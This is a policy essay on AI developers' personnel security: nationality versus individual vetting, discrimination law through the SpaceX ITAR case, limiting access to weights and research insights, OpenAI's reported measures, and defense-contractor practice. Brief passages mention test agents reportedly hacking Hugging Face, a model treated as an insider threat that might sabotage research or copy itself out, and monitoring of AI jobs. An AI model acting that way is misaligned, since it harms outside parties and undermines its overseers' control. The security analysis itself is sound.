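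Developers could do more of the work themselves. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that frontier developers have begun to advertise explicitly for counter-intelligence staff. But an in-house team would still be subject to state rules on privacy and automated decisions. Mitch and colleagues mention another California rule that bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application.

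Khawam and Schnabel propose two remedies. The government could do the vetting, keep the sensitive information, and send the developer only a recommendation about access. Alternatively, Congress could override the state's procedural requirements only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

Both remedies would disadvantage honest candidates. A candidate who hears only "not recommended" and can't read the report has no way to point out that it confuses her with someone of the same name. Any confidential process should therefore let the candidate respond to an outline of the concerns, or at least have a second official review each refusal.

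### Nationality or the individual

The best argument for a nationality rule is that it is easy to apply correctly. A personnel officer can check a passport or green card in minutes, without having to judge a colleague's friendships or debts. Another officer would reach the same answer, and an auditor can verify it a year later.

The rule also fits existing export law. If only US persons work on the restricted side, and only inside the United States, the company doesn't have to work out which files or model outputs count as controlled technology for each foreign employee, which can be difficult. Khawam and Schnabel, who oppose a general bar on foreign staff, concede that a developer can't always know in advance whether a model's output will fall under the Commerce Department's rules or the stricter military ones. Under the military rules, the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese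 nationals.

Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that several Trump administration officials regard the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security vulnerability, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Doubts about private vetting strengthen the argument for a nationality test, because a company that can't detect a trained agent may prefer a rule that doesn't depend on detecting one.

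A nationality rule only helps against spies who are foreign persons, and an intelligence service can choose to recruit Americans instead. Mint describes training sessions in which OpenAI warned its staff about strangers who offer money, listen in cafes or try to seduce employees. All of these approaches could work on an American. In the invented example, a company that relied on nationality alone would shut out 300 people, most of them presumably harmless, and would know only the legal status of the other 700.

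Khawam and Schnabel argue for judging people by their contacts and conduct. They point to section 126.18 of the military export rules, under which nationality alone doesn't rule out access. For certain transfers, an organisation can instead screen its employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with a government's agents. A developer could use the same method, although section 126.18 wouldn't necessarily make the developer's disclosures legal.

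They also warn that shutting out foreign researchers would help China, which recruits AI talent through state programmes such as Qiming and has pursued leading researchers with no previous ties to the country. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how many people would leave.

Individual vetting may be closer to a nationality rule than it sounds. An engineer from Shanghai who visits her parents every year and sends them money has travel, family and financial ties to China. If a reviewer simply counts these ties, she will fail for much the same reason as under a nationality rule. The reviewer has to ask whether anyone could use them to put pressure on her, and the company has to accept that some of those judgements will be wrong.

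Vetting cannot replace a licence either. Commerce's rules let nationals of some partner countries receive certain technology without one, but contain no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel would handle the hardest cases by keeping some employees off particular tasks, such as tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, while still letting them use the model for other work.

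Where the law leaves the choice open, individual vetting is the better test for a developer's core research. It examines everyone who gets sensitive access, including citizens, and doesn't exclude half of a team like the one in the invented example before anyone has assessed them. The developer should still keep an up-to-date record of who is a US person, in case the Commerce Department sends another letter like the one in June.

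## Hiring by nationality without breaking discrimination law

A developer that has to apply a US-person test can learn from SpaceX, which asks every applicant about their legal status because of export controls. In 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX of applying the test too strictly and excluding refugees and asylees, whom the export rules treat like citizens. The department dropped the case in 2025, before any judge ruled on the accusation.

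### What ITAR requires of SpaceX

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit uses much of the same technology as a long-range missile, so ITAR covers much of SpaceX's work. SpaceX sued to stop the Justice Department's case, and in its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023) it says that the technology behind Starship, its largest rocket, falls substantially under ITAR, missile controls and the EAR. It also says that all of its employees, who then numbered more than 13,000, have access to controlled technology and data.

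ITAR prohibits SpaceX from disclosing controlled technical data to a foreign person without the government's permission, but it does not regulate whom the company hires. If SpaceX wants to hire an engineer on a work visa, it can apply for that permission or assign the engineer work that involves no controlled data. It needs no permission to share the data with a US person, a category that includes refugees and asylees.

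The penalties may explain why employers are overcautious. According to SpaceX, an ITAR violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and the company could also lose government contracts. The civil penalty for unlawfully rejecting an applicant because of citizenship status was then between $557 and $4,465. A recruiter who compares the two might turn away anyone whose status looks unusual. But showing ITAR-controlled data to a genuine refugee is not an export violation, so rejecting her doesn't prevent one.

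### The Justice Department's complaint

The Justice Department's August 2023 *Complaint* alleges that SpaceX discouraged refugees and asylees from applying, and that it failed to fairly consider, or refused to hire, those who applied anyway. The allegations cover hiring from at least September 2018 to at least May 2022.

Some of the evidence was public. In June 2020 Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, posted that US law required "at least a green card to be hired at SpaceX". He had said much the same at a conference in 2016, but mentioned then that the government could grant special permission. The department counted at least 14 job advertisements and other recruiting messages stating that SpaceX could hire only citizens and permanent residents. A recruiter repeated this at an online Georgia Tech career fair with about 719 participants.

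SpaceX's application form listed "refugee" and "asylee" as separate options, so the company had the information to apply the rule correctly. The Justice Department alleges that recruiters nevertheless rejected people who chose those options, often with the code "not authorized to work/ITAR ineligible". One rejected applicant was an asylee with a Georgia Tech degree and more than nine years of relevant engineering experience. Other rejections had neutral codes. In June 2020, for example, a senior recruiter recorded that an asylee lacked preferred qualifications, while a hiring manager listed the reason as "not U.S. citizen or green card".

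Over the whole period, SpaceX hired more than 10,000 people. Only one had identified himself as an asylee in his application, and none had identified as refugees. SpaceX hired him about four months after it learned of the investigation.

These figures mean little without the number of refugees and asylees who applied. SpaceX says that Starbase, its site in Texas, received about 72,000 applications, including about 170 from people who described themselves as refugees or asylees. If the share was the same across the company and these applicants were hired at the same rate as everyone else, SpaceX would have hired about 24 of them. The estimate is rough, because Starbase may be unusual and SpaceX says that many people who claim either status don't have it. But even if half the claims were wrong, it would have hired about 12. The gap is consistent with the department's account, though differences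 in qualifications could explain part of it.

### SpaceX's defence and the end of the case

SpaceX denied discriminating and said it had hired hundreds of noncitizens, including some foreign persons for whom it needed government permission. If so, a green card was not a requirement, despite what Musk had said. But "noncitizens" includes permanent residents, whom the department never accused SpaceX of excluding, so the figure is little evidence of how SpaceX treated refugees and asylees.

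SpaceX also argued that the remedies the department wanted could expose it to export penalties, since some of the supposed refugees and asylees might turn out to be foreign persons. An employer can deal with that risk by checking documents before it gives anyone access, and SpaceX already did so, according to the department's complaint.

SpaceX never had to prove its defence. In September 2023 it sued in a federal court in Texas, arguing that the Justice Department's in-house judges could not constitutionally hear the case. Judge Rolando Olvera halted the department's case on November 8. LexisNexis' *Judge* (2023) quotes his finding that SpaceX would probably win under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how officials are appointed, because the Attorney General could not review those judges' decisions. He found SpaceX's claim to a jury trial less persuasive, according to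 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v. Bell*. His ruling did not address whether SpaceX had discriminated.

On February 21, 2025, a month into President Trump's second term, the government dropped its case "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring the same case again. The Justice Department's *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025) gives no reason and notes that SpaceX had not yet answered the complaint. Olvera closed SpaceX's own lawsuit as moot on March 3. Because nobody ruled on the allegations, another employer can't cite the outcome as proof that SpaceX's hiring was lawful.

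### How SpaceX hires and whether the limits hurt it

SpaceX reworded its job advertisements after the complaint, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023). Under the new wording, engineering jobs are open to citizens and nationals, permanent residents, refugees, asylees, and anyone else eligible for the required State Department authorization. An AI developer could use similar wording, naming the Commerce Department where its licence is the one required.

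The wording lets visa holders apply, but SpaceX must still be willing to seek authorization for them. It seems to have rarely done so. According to data it gave the government, everyone it hired between September 2018 and September 2020 was a citizen or permanent resident. JURIST reports that in August 2023 Musk again said the company would not hire anyone without permanent residency, which contradicts the later advertisements.

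There is no clear sign that SpaceX's hiring has suffered. The company says it received more than 1,084,000 applications for about 11,500 advertised jobs during the period in the complaint, and that about 1 percent of them led to a hire. It also cites the survey firm Universum, which ranked it the most attractive US employer for engineering students from 2020 to 2022. SpaceX launched more rockets in the first nine months of 2023 than in all of 2022. But these are the company's own figures from a court filing, and they can't show whether it missed exceptional engineers who were on visas or never applied.

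An AI developer with the same rule would probably lose more than SpaceX does. Other American rocket companies work under ITAR, so an engineer on a visa can't easily leave SpaceX for a domestic rival, but an AI researcher could join another developer in the same city. SpaceX has also hired under these limits since at least 2012, when Musk advised foreigners who wanted to work there to get a green card. An AI developer would be imposing the limits on teams that already depend on foreign researchers.

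SpaceX also differs from a company with a split workforce because it says everyone there has access to controlled data, so it applies the test to the whole company. The Justice Department claimed only that "many" jobs required such access, and noted that SpaceX also hires cooks, dishwashers and baristas. A developer that restricts only its most sensitive work would have even less reason to apply the test to everyone.

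### What discrimination law prohibits

The statute in the SpaceX case was 8 U.S.C. 1324b, part of federal immigration law. It applies to employers with more than three employees and prohibits discrimination by citizenship status or national origin in hiring, recruitment for a fee, and dismissal (U.S. Code, 2020).

The rule on citizenship status protects citizens and nationals, refugees, asylees, most permanent residents and a few smaller groups, but not people on ordinary work visas. The export rules count nearly the same people as US persons, but a permanent resident who doesn't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible loses protection under the citizenship status rule while remaining a US person.

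National origin means the country that a person or their family comes from, and the law protects visa holders from national-origin discrimination too. For an employer as large as a frontier developer, most national-origin cases fall under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 instead of section 1324b. Suppose Daniel was born in China and later became a US citizen. A citizens-only rule would let him join the restricted side, but a manager who kept him out because of his birthplace would be discriminating by national origin.

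Section 1324b allows an employer to discriminate by citizenship status where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or where the Attorney General finds it essential for doing business with the government. Hogan Lovells' *DOJ enforcement of U.S. export controls compliance in context of anti-discrimination laws* (2024) warns that there is no good-faith exception, so an employer that misreads the export rules while trying to obey them can still face penalties. The statute also lets an employer prefer a citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen. A developer could use this to choose between two finalists, but not to reject every noncitizen before comparing candidates.

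Title VII has a national-security exception in section 703(g). An employer may refuse someone a job if they haven't met a security requirement that the job carries under a government programme based on a statute or executive order. The exception would cover a candidate whom the government has denied a clearance the job requires. It would not normally cover a company's private vetting, because the company sets those requirements itself. A developer that vets its own staff should therefore put the same questions, such as whether they have current contact with foreign officials, to everyone at the same level of access.

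Visa holders may also be able to sue under a separate civil rights law, 42 U.S.C. 1981. Hogan Lovells notes that it prohibits discrimination based on alienage, which means not being a US citizen.

### Employers that misread the export rules

Several employers have paid penalties for mistakes like the one alleged at SpaceX. According to the Justice Department, Setpoint Systems considered only citizens for professional jobs because it misunderstood ITAR, and it paid $17,475. Honda Aircraft also allowed permanent residents but left out refugees and asylees, and it paid $44,626. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under* (2019) explains that Honda had misread "U.S. persons" in both sets of export rules. These cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the department's conclusions.

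The closest parallel to splitting an existing workforce is the case of Clifford Chance, an international law firm. The Justice Department announced that the firm had agreed to pay a $132,000 penalty and to offer lost wages to three people it had taken off a project. A developer could make the same mistake by restricting a project to citizens and moving green-card holders elsewhere.

General Motors paid $365,000 over the way it checked workers' status, according to the Justice Department. It required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport, although a green card proves that someone is a US person. It also combined its export check with Form I-9, which employers use to verify that a new employee may work in the United States. Employees may choose which valid documents to show for the I-9, but GM demanded particular ones from noncitizens.

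Georgia Tech paid $500,000 because its recruiting website let employers screen out students by citizenship status, and more than 30 employers that used the site paid a total of over $2.5 million. Under the settlement, described by Hogan Lovells, an employer posting a job restricted by citizenship status on the site must now cite the law or quote the contract clause that requires the restriction. A developer could require the same of its own hiring managers.

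### Three situations at an AI developer

A hiring restriction can be lawful for one job and unlawful for another at the same company. The table shows how section 1324b's rule on citizenship status would apply to hiring.

| Reason for the restriction | Permanent resident, refugee or asylee | Engineer on a work visa |
|---|---|---|
| Classified contract that requires citizens | The developer may exclude them from jobs on the contract | The developer may exclude them from jobs on the contract |
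| Commerce licence requirement for foreign persons | The developer must consider them like citizens | Not protected; needs a licence before doing controlled work |
| The developer's own citizens-only rule | Excluding them is generally unlawful | Not protected, but may be able to sue under other laws |

A developer with a classified contract may require citizenship for jobs that involve classified information, because clearances are normally open only to citizens. It can't use the contract to justify a citizens-only rule for the team training its next commercial model.

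If Commerce again required a licence before any foreign person could use a certain model, the developer would still have no reason to turn away permanent residents, refugees or asylees. The confusion in June between "foreign person" and "foreign national" therefore mattered for hiring. A company that read the order as covering every noncitizen and stopped hiring green-card holders would have gone beyond what Lutnick's letter required, and could not have relied on good faith as a defence.

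The developer might prefer not to hire visa holders, to avoid applying for licences. Section 1324b's rule on citizenship status would probably allow this, but it could lead to a lawsuit under section 1981. If the company sought licences for British engineers but not for Chinese ones, it could also face a claim under Title VII. Its best defence would be a real difference in the licensing rules for the two nationalities. It should classify candidates by current citizenship or permanent residency, as the EAR do, rather than by birthplace.

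The developer also has to decide whose status to check. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), a fact sheet for employers, recommends checking only people whose jobs involve controlled items and keeping their documents separate from the I-9 files. Honda's settlement agreement with the Justice Department went further and barred questions about specific citizenship status for jobs that don't need access to controlled material.

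This advice makes it harder to prepare for a sudden order. A list of every employee's status would have helped Anthropic in June, but collecting one means asking many people who do no controlled work about their status. A reasonable compromise is to record the status of people who handle weights, training code or unreleased models, and to tell them why. The company could check other staff if an order arrived, though some might lose access for a few days while they found their documents.

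**A voluntary citizens-only rule** carries the most legal risk, because no law or contract requires the restriction. In the invented company of 1,000, it would exclude 200 permanent residents and other US persons as well as the 300 people on visas. If the company rejected 200 protected applicants for this reason, the penalties could reach $893,000 at the 2023 rates. A frontier developer could afford that, but a judge could also order it to hire the rejected applicants, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. The judge could also award them back pay starting as early as two years before they complained, minus what they had earned elsewhere.

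Section 1324b mentions hiring and dismissal but not assignments, so a developer might argue that it can still reassign existing staff freely. The Clifford Chance settlement suggests that the Justice Department would disagree. The U.S. Code also lists lifting restrictions on an employee's assignments among the remedies a judge can order. Title VII does cover assignments, so an employee who suspected that national origin was the real reason for a reassignment could sue under that law.

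Enforcement has been uncertain since the department dropped the SpaceX case. In a case brought by Walmart, a federal court in Georgia had also found the department's in-house process unconstitutional. But Hogan Lovells points out that neither that ruling nor the one in the SpaceX case applies nationwide. Under section 1324b, an applicant who alleges deliberate discrimination can also bring a case before one of the in-house judges if the department doesn't act within 120 days. A developer that relies on weak enforcement therefore still risks a case from someone it rejects.

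A voluntary US-persons-only rule would be less risky than a citizens-only rule because it would exclude only the 300 visa holders, whom section 1324b doesn't protect from citizenship-status discrimination. They could still try to sue under section 1981 or state law. A developer in California would need separate advice on the state's rules, since the Justice Department's fact sheet covers only federal immigration law.

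## Deciding which work to restrict

An admission test excludes more people when it covers more work. If the invented company of 1,000 restricts only the 12 jobs that involve moving model weights, a US-person rule might exclude six people from them. If it restricts all its core research, the same rule could exclude 175. A developer should therefore decide which work needs restricting before it applies the test.

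### A procedure in four steps

1. List the assets. These include the weights of each model, the training code, unreleased models, the results of sensitive tests, unpublished methods and government data.
2. For each asset, list every system and person that can reach it. Backups, contractors, search tools and AI agents belong on the list, though companies easily forget them.
3. Mark which access the work truly needs, and what kind. Copying a model, running it, asking it questions and reading a summary of its test results are all different.
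4. Draw the smallest boundary that protects the asset and leaves every team able to function.

Suppose that 240 people at the invented company can open the storage that holds the next model's weights. The third step might go like this:

- 60 product engineers only send the model questions and read its answers, which they could do through an internal tool.
- 90 researchers run experiments on the model. They could submit each experiment to a system that loads the weights for them and returns the results.
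- 50 people on the training team start and monitor training runs, but have no reason to take a copy of the file.
- 40 infrastructure engineers keep the storage working, and 12 of them sometimes move weights between machines.

The company could cut the number of people able to copy the weights from 240 to 12 without cancelling anyone's project. It would have to build the internal tool and the experiment system first, and some researchers would take longer to find their bugs.

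The fourth step is partly a check on the third. If only one of the 12 people inside the boundary knows how to restore a backup, the company needs to include another person who does. It should also compare the boundary with its admission test, because a boundary that works with 12 people may not work with only the six who pass.

### Why ideas are harder to confine than weights

The draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues takes this approach to weights much further. Systems that work directly with the weights would run in "weight enclaves", small isolated areas inside a larger restricted network. Only four kinds of work need that access: training, fine-tuning, running the model, and studying its internal workings. All code would have to pass testing and receive a digital signature before running in an enclave, so nobody could write and run code there interactively. A physical limit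 on outgoing data would make the weights hard to extract even if other defences failed. These controls would let many people work on a model while keeping the number who could take it very small.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20 experts to extend RAND's earlier work on model weights to algorithmic secrets, which it calls insights. Insights are harder to isolate than weights, which a developer can keep on servers and off laptops. The same insight may be in code, a design document, a chat message and several people's heads, and the RAND team doubts that a company can isolate it completely.

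Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. The attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used by most current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The experts consistently rank human approaches, including casual conversation, as the top threat. Insights can also leak through chat systems. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. A strict limit on who could copy the model's weights would not have prevented this theft.

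Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list properties that can help a developer choose which insights to restrict. Four affect how easily an insight leaks: its size, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can work it out from the product. Two more affect its value to a thief: whether it works on other models, and how soon someone will supersede or rediscover it.

Ruth's team might have two unpublished methods. One is a long repair to a fault in the company's own training software. It would be useless elsewhere, so ordinary access controls are enough. The other makes any training run cheaper, takes two sentences to explain and can't be detected from the model's answers. It is worth putting in a compartment, provided most training engineers don't need to understand it. If they do, the company has to admit them all to the compartment or accept that the secret may not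 last long.

The RAND team also describes how one request would be handled under its five levels of protection. A researcher who chooses training data needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data mix. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second level, the recipe's owners give her only the summary her work requires. At the third, each team has a codename, and the owners send the summary through a logged channel. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her request goes through an administrator who can't see its technical content.

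She needs the same summary in every case, so the third step of the procedure gives the same answer at every level, and the company has to decide how much inconvenience to accept in enforcing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable at the third level and to reshape how a company operates at the fourth and fifth. A developer can also choose different levels for different assets, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights.

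### Six activities at a developer

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. The table applies the procedure to these and four other activities.

| Activity | Access the work needs | What to restrict |
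|---|---|---|
| Pretraining research | Training code, experimental results, discussion with colleagues | Individual methods that would help a rival most |
| Weight storage | The ability to copy and move weights | All of it, to a few named custodians |
| Reinforcement learning | The ability to run and change an unreleased model, often one that uses tools | The model and the systems it trains in, but not the writing of ordinary tasks |
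| Dangerous-capability tests | An unreleased model, sometimes without safeguards | The unsafeguarded model, the prompts that work and the detailed results |
| Government deployments | The customer's data and a finished model | Whatever the contract requires |
| Product engineering | The model's answers, speed and cost | Nothing by default; early access to a new model by name |

Pretraining research is the hardest to divide because an experiment on data may change how someone else should design the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several internal boundaries a company could draw. For example, it could separate new model designs and data methods from each other or from the rest of the company, future research plans from existing capabilities, or general improvements from methods specific to dangerous capabilities. The last boundary would probably disrupt the fewest people, since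 most researchers don't need to know which prompts draw weapons information out of a model.

Government deployments need a boundary in both directions, since the cleared team doesn't need the training code and Ruth doesn't need the agency's data.

### What OpenAI has restricted

OpenAI restricted some projects to employees with specific permission, a practice called "information tenting", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. During development of its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, only colleagues with access could discuss it. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds that OpenAI limited where staff could discuss sensitive work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that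 the changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January. All three accounts rely on one Financial Times report with unnamed sources, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Staff warnings reported by The Indian Express in November 2026 suggest the separation was less complete. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so access to it exposed many projects. The company also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. OpenAI replied that it held much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository contained no model weights or critical details of its models.

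Both accounts could be true, because a company can keep outsiders from a project's meetings while leaving some of its code where most engineers can read it. A hacker who gets into one engineer's account may also be able to read that shared code. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and reached the shared repository among other systems.

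Thibault Sottiaux, the executive overseeing product development, reportedly moved production engineers to security in August, soon after taking charge of securing internal systems. The move suggests a serious effort, but it doesn't show whether anyone lost access to anything. In November OpenAI announced that an outside firm, Cathedral, would help test its defences in another round of security work.

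OpenAI had meanwhile introduced a second kind of restriction, which applied to computing jobs instead of people. In July, AI agents that it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused its frontier models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of job to decide whether it could resume. This was close to the third step of the procedure.

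On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published between those dates, describes putting the strictest safeguards on work involving Astra or hacking. Many Astra jobs had not yet moved to more secure systems, and safety research went first. The company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". These measures limited what a model could access, and OpenAI didn't say that they changed which employees could use it. A developer needs to restrict both, because a trustworthy researcher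 can still run an unsafe job.

### Unreleased models as everyday tools

An engineer who can't join a secret aircraft project doesn't learn what is inside it, but can usually keep using the same design software. At an AI developer, the secret project may also be the best tool available to employees. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stage between research and public release in which employees use a model for practical work. An engineer excluded at that stage doesn't learn what the new model can do, and also writes code with a worse assistant than colleagues who have access.

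Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI paused internal use of a model over safety problems and later restored it in a limited form. Employees had used the model for long, open-ended tasks, including mathematical work that the company says disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI paused use because of the model's behaviour, not because it doubted the trustworthiness of staff, but anyone without access still lost the tool for such work.

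Keeping researchers off the newest model can quickly add up to a lot of lost work. Suppose the next model saves each researcher five hours a week compared with the one already on sale. If 230 researchers have to stay on the older model, the company loses 1,150 hours a week, or the work of about 29 people. The loss will probably grow as models do more of the research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer close to automating AI research to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it.

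A developer can reduce the loss by letting uncleared staff use a model without giving them access to its weights, training methods or test results. Daniel, for example, could ask the new model for help with his code through a logged tool, with the model's safeguards on. This wouldn't satisfy an order like the one Anthropic received in June, which covered use of the model itself. Someone could also train an imitation on the model's answers, which is why Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the assets that need protection.

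Training data can also undo the separation. If the company trained its internal assistant on Ruth's research notes, Daniel might learn her method by asking the assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controlling the use of sensitive insights as training data from their second level up, well below the level at which they would ask a company for separate buildings.

### Which side an AI agent is on

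An AI agent uses an account with permissions to carry out tasks for someone, such as searching documents, editing code or running experiments. If the company gives one agent access to every repository so that it can help everyone, each employee can indirectly reach everything the agent can.

Daniel might ask such an agent why the last training run was so cheap. The agent could read the restricted code and write him a clear explanation. He would not have opened any restricted files himself, and the access log would show only the agent's account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify this risk with coding assistants and research tools, and security staff at frontier developers told them it was a growing concern. In OpenAI's recording-device case, an internal AI tool helped the engineer find documents.

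AI agents also make a messy codebase less effective at hiding secrets. The size and complexity of OpenAI's shared repository may once have deterred people looking for them, but an agent can now search it. A developer that relied on nobody having time to read its code has lost that protection, even if its access permissions haven't changed.

An agent can't pass a background check or hold a green card, so a company has to use the agent's account to place it on the restricted or unrestricted side. The simplest rule is that an agent working for Daniel can open only what Daniel can open. An agent working for Ruth should keep its memory and notes on the restricted side, and anything it writes from restricted material should stay there until someone approves its release. At the fourth RAND level, software would enforce part of this by marking every copy or extract of a sensitive file and blocking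 its transfer. That level also rules out coding assistants that run on outside systems.

An AI agent's model may need tighter protection than the agent's work. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in an enclave but run AI-designed experiments outside it, in confined environments with few privileges. Their draft also treats a model as an insider threat if it tries to sabotage research or copy itself out, though this first version has no measures specific to that problem.

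Monitoring can catch some breaches that permissions don't prevent. OpenAI says that if its system flags a likely serious breach, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. That is a significant amount for a company whose researchers compete for computing time.

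### Narrow, middle and wide lines

A developer can combine these decisions to draw a narrow, middle or wide line around restricted work. The table uses the invented company and assumes that half the people in each group are foreign persons, the same share as on its training team.

| Line | Who is on the restricted side | People | Excluded by a US-person rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | People who can move weights | 12 | 6 | Unreleased models, test results and training methods |
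| Middle | Also people who use unreleased models or run sensitive tests | 120 | 60 | Methods that reach the general side through code and conversation |
| Wide | Everyone in core research | 350 | 175 | What 350 people remember and repeat |

The narrow line costs little and protects the asset a thief could use most quickly. The middle line adds the training team, who know many of the secret methods, but it doesn't stop them from discussing those methods with colleagues outside the line. It also takes the newest model away from everyone else, unless the company offers them the limited use described above. The wide line keeps most research conversations within the cleared group, but that group has 350 people, and without further compartments each of them could learn nearly everything.

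Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for something close to the wide line in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He claimed that stealing American developers' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or separation between projects. The Indian Express reported that he had written an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" in 2023, while still at the company.

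Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a developer needed to know the details of any given breakthrough, and that the company could vet, separate and closely monitor those people. He pointed to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation. He wanted much stricter measures, with government help, to protect against an all-out effort by a foreign state. Every researcher would work in a SCIF, data centres would have no outside connection, and no code would run until several people had approved it.

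Critics objected that such measures would slow American developers too much. Aschenbrenner replied that a 10 percent slowdown might hurt one company competing with others, but that the country would gain if every developer accepted it, because keeping an advantage that grows at 90 percent of the old speed is better than having all of it stolen. He also expected the government to impose a crackdown eventually, and thought developers would lose less time by tightening security gradually than all at once.

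The second reply is persuasive, since OpenAI had to pause research in 2026 while it rebuilt systems it was already using. The first depends heavily on Aschenbrenner's numbers, and he offered the 10 percent slowdown only as an illustration. Suppose a developer makes ten new discoveries a year and a third of them leak, leaving it with 6.7 that rivals don't have. If a lockdown slows research by 10 percent and halves the share that leaks, the developer keeps 7.5. But if the slowdown is 30 percent, it keeps only 5.8 and would have done better without the lockdown.

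He also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction, because someone can copy an idea without leaving evidence.

A developer should draw the narrow line immediately, since it has few drawbacks and doesn't depend on any forecast about espionage. It should then restrict sensitive tests and models without safeguards, and give other staff logged use of new models where the law allows. For research methods, protecting a few projects at a time would be better than putting the whole department in one restricted group. If, as Aschenbrenner estimates, only dozens of people need the details of a breakthrough, a line around 350 people admits far too many.

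## How defense contractors separate classified programs

Defense contractors have run secret programs inside ordinary companies for decades, and government rules specify much of how they do it. The strictest rules cover special access programs, classified activities that the Defense Department protects more tightly than other secrets at the same classification level. The extra protections include access lists, nicknames or code words for the protected information, and officials who decide who has a need-to-know (U.S. Air Force, 1995). The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense approves each program in writing and reports on it to Congress every year.

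### From a contract to a working program

Suppose a company that makes radars wins a contract to design one for a secret aircraft. Under the clearance rule and the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), it would set up the program roughly in this order:

1. Contract: the government attaches a form with the security requirements. An addendum names the special access programs involved, and the company can't get access to any others under that contract.
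2. Facility clearance: the company must hold one, as must any subcontractor that needs access.
3. Senior manager: the person with ultimate authority over the facility takes responsibility for its security. This is typically the chief executive or majority owner, according to Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*.
4. Security officers: the senior manager appoints a facility security officer, who directs the protective measures, and an official who runs the insider threat program. A special access program also has its own security officer.
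5. Rooms: a government official reviews the building plans, inspects the finished room before anyone uses it for the program, and has it inspected again at least every three years.
6. Computers: the company gets separate approval for the systems that will handle classified information. The process fills a manual of its own, DCSA's *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020).
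7. People: the government approves each participant by name, and a security officer then briefs them on what they must protect.

An engineer at the company can join the program only if someone who already has access nominates her and explains why the program needs her. She can't ask to join, even if she has the right clearance. She fills in a security questionnaire, unless she has completed one within the past year, and signs a secrecy agreement before her briefing. Nominees must normally be US citizens. Under the manual, dual citizens count as US citizens, and officials may not base a risk assessment solely on nationality or country of origin.

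The manual generally bans devices that store, record or transmit information from the room, though it allows a simple fitness tracker with no microphone, camera or Wi-Fi. Officials may require badges once staff can no longer recognise everyone who has access, which normally happens when more than 25 people use the room. Two programs can share a facility, but the company needs a separate enclosed area inside it if some people know about only one of the programs.

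When the engineer leaves the program, a security officer collects her materials, reminds her that the secrecy agreement still binds her, and explains what she may put on her résumé. The same happens if she is away for more than 180 days, even on parental leave, unless she still needs access.

### Working with people who can't be told

The program still needs ordinary company services, and IT staff are the hardest to keep out because an administrator can often read what is on its machines. The manual therefore treats them as part of the program. Where the government caps the number of people with access, IT and security staff count towards the cap, so a program with 60 places and eight such staff has 52 left for everyone else.

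Procurement staff need government approval before they tell a supplier anything secret. Before then, they can discuss only general topics that don't reveal the agency or the scope of the work. A buyer for the radar program could ask how small a supplier can make a cooling unit, but couldn't say what it will cool.

Lawyers and finance staff can do some of their work from unclassified papers. The Defense Department wants the contract's security form to be unclassified or only lightly controlled where possible, with the classified details in a separate addendum. An accountant can pay an invoice for a radar without knowing how it works, but someone with access has to compare the spending with the technical progress to tell whether the company is getting what it pays for.

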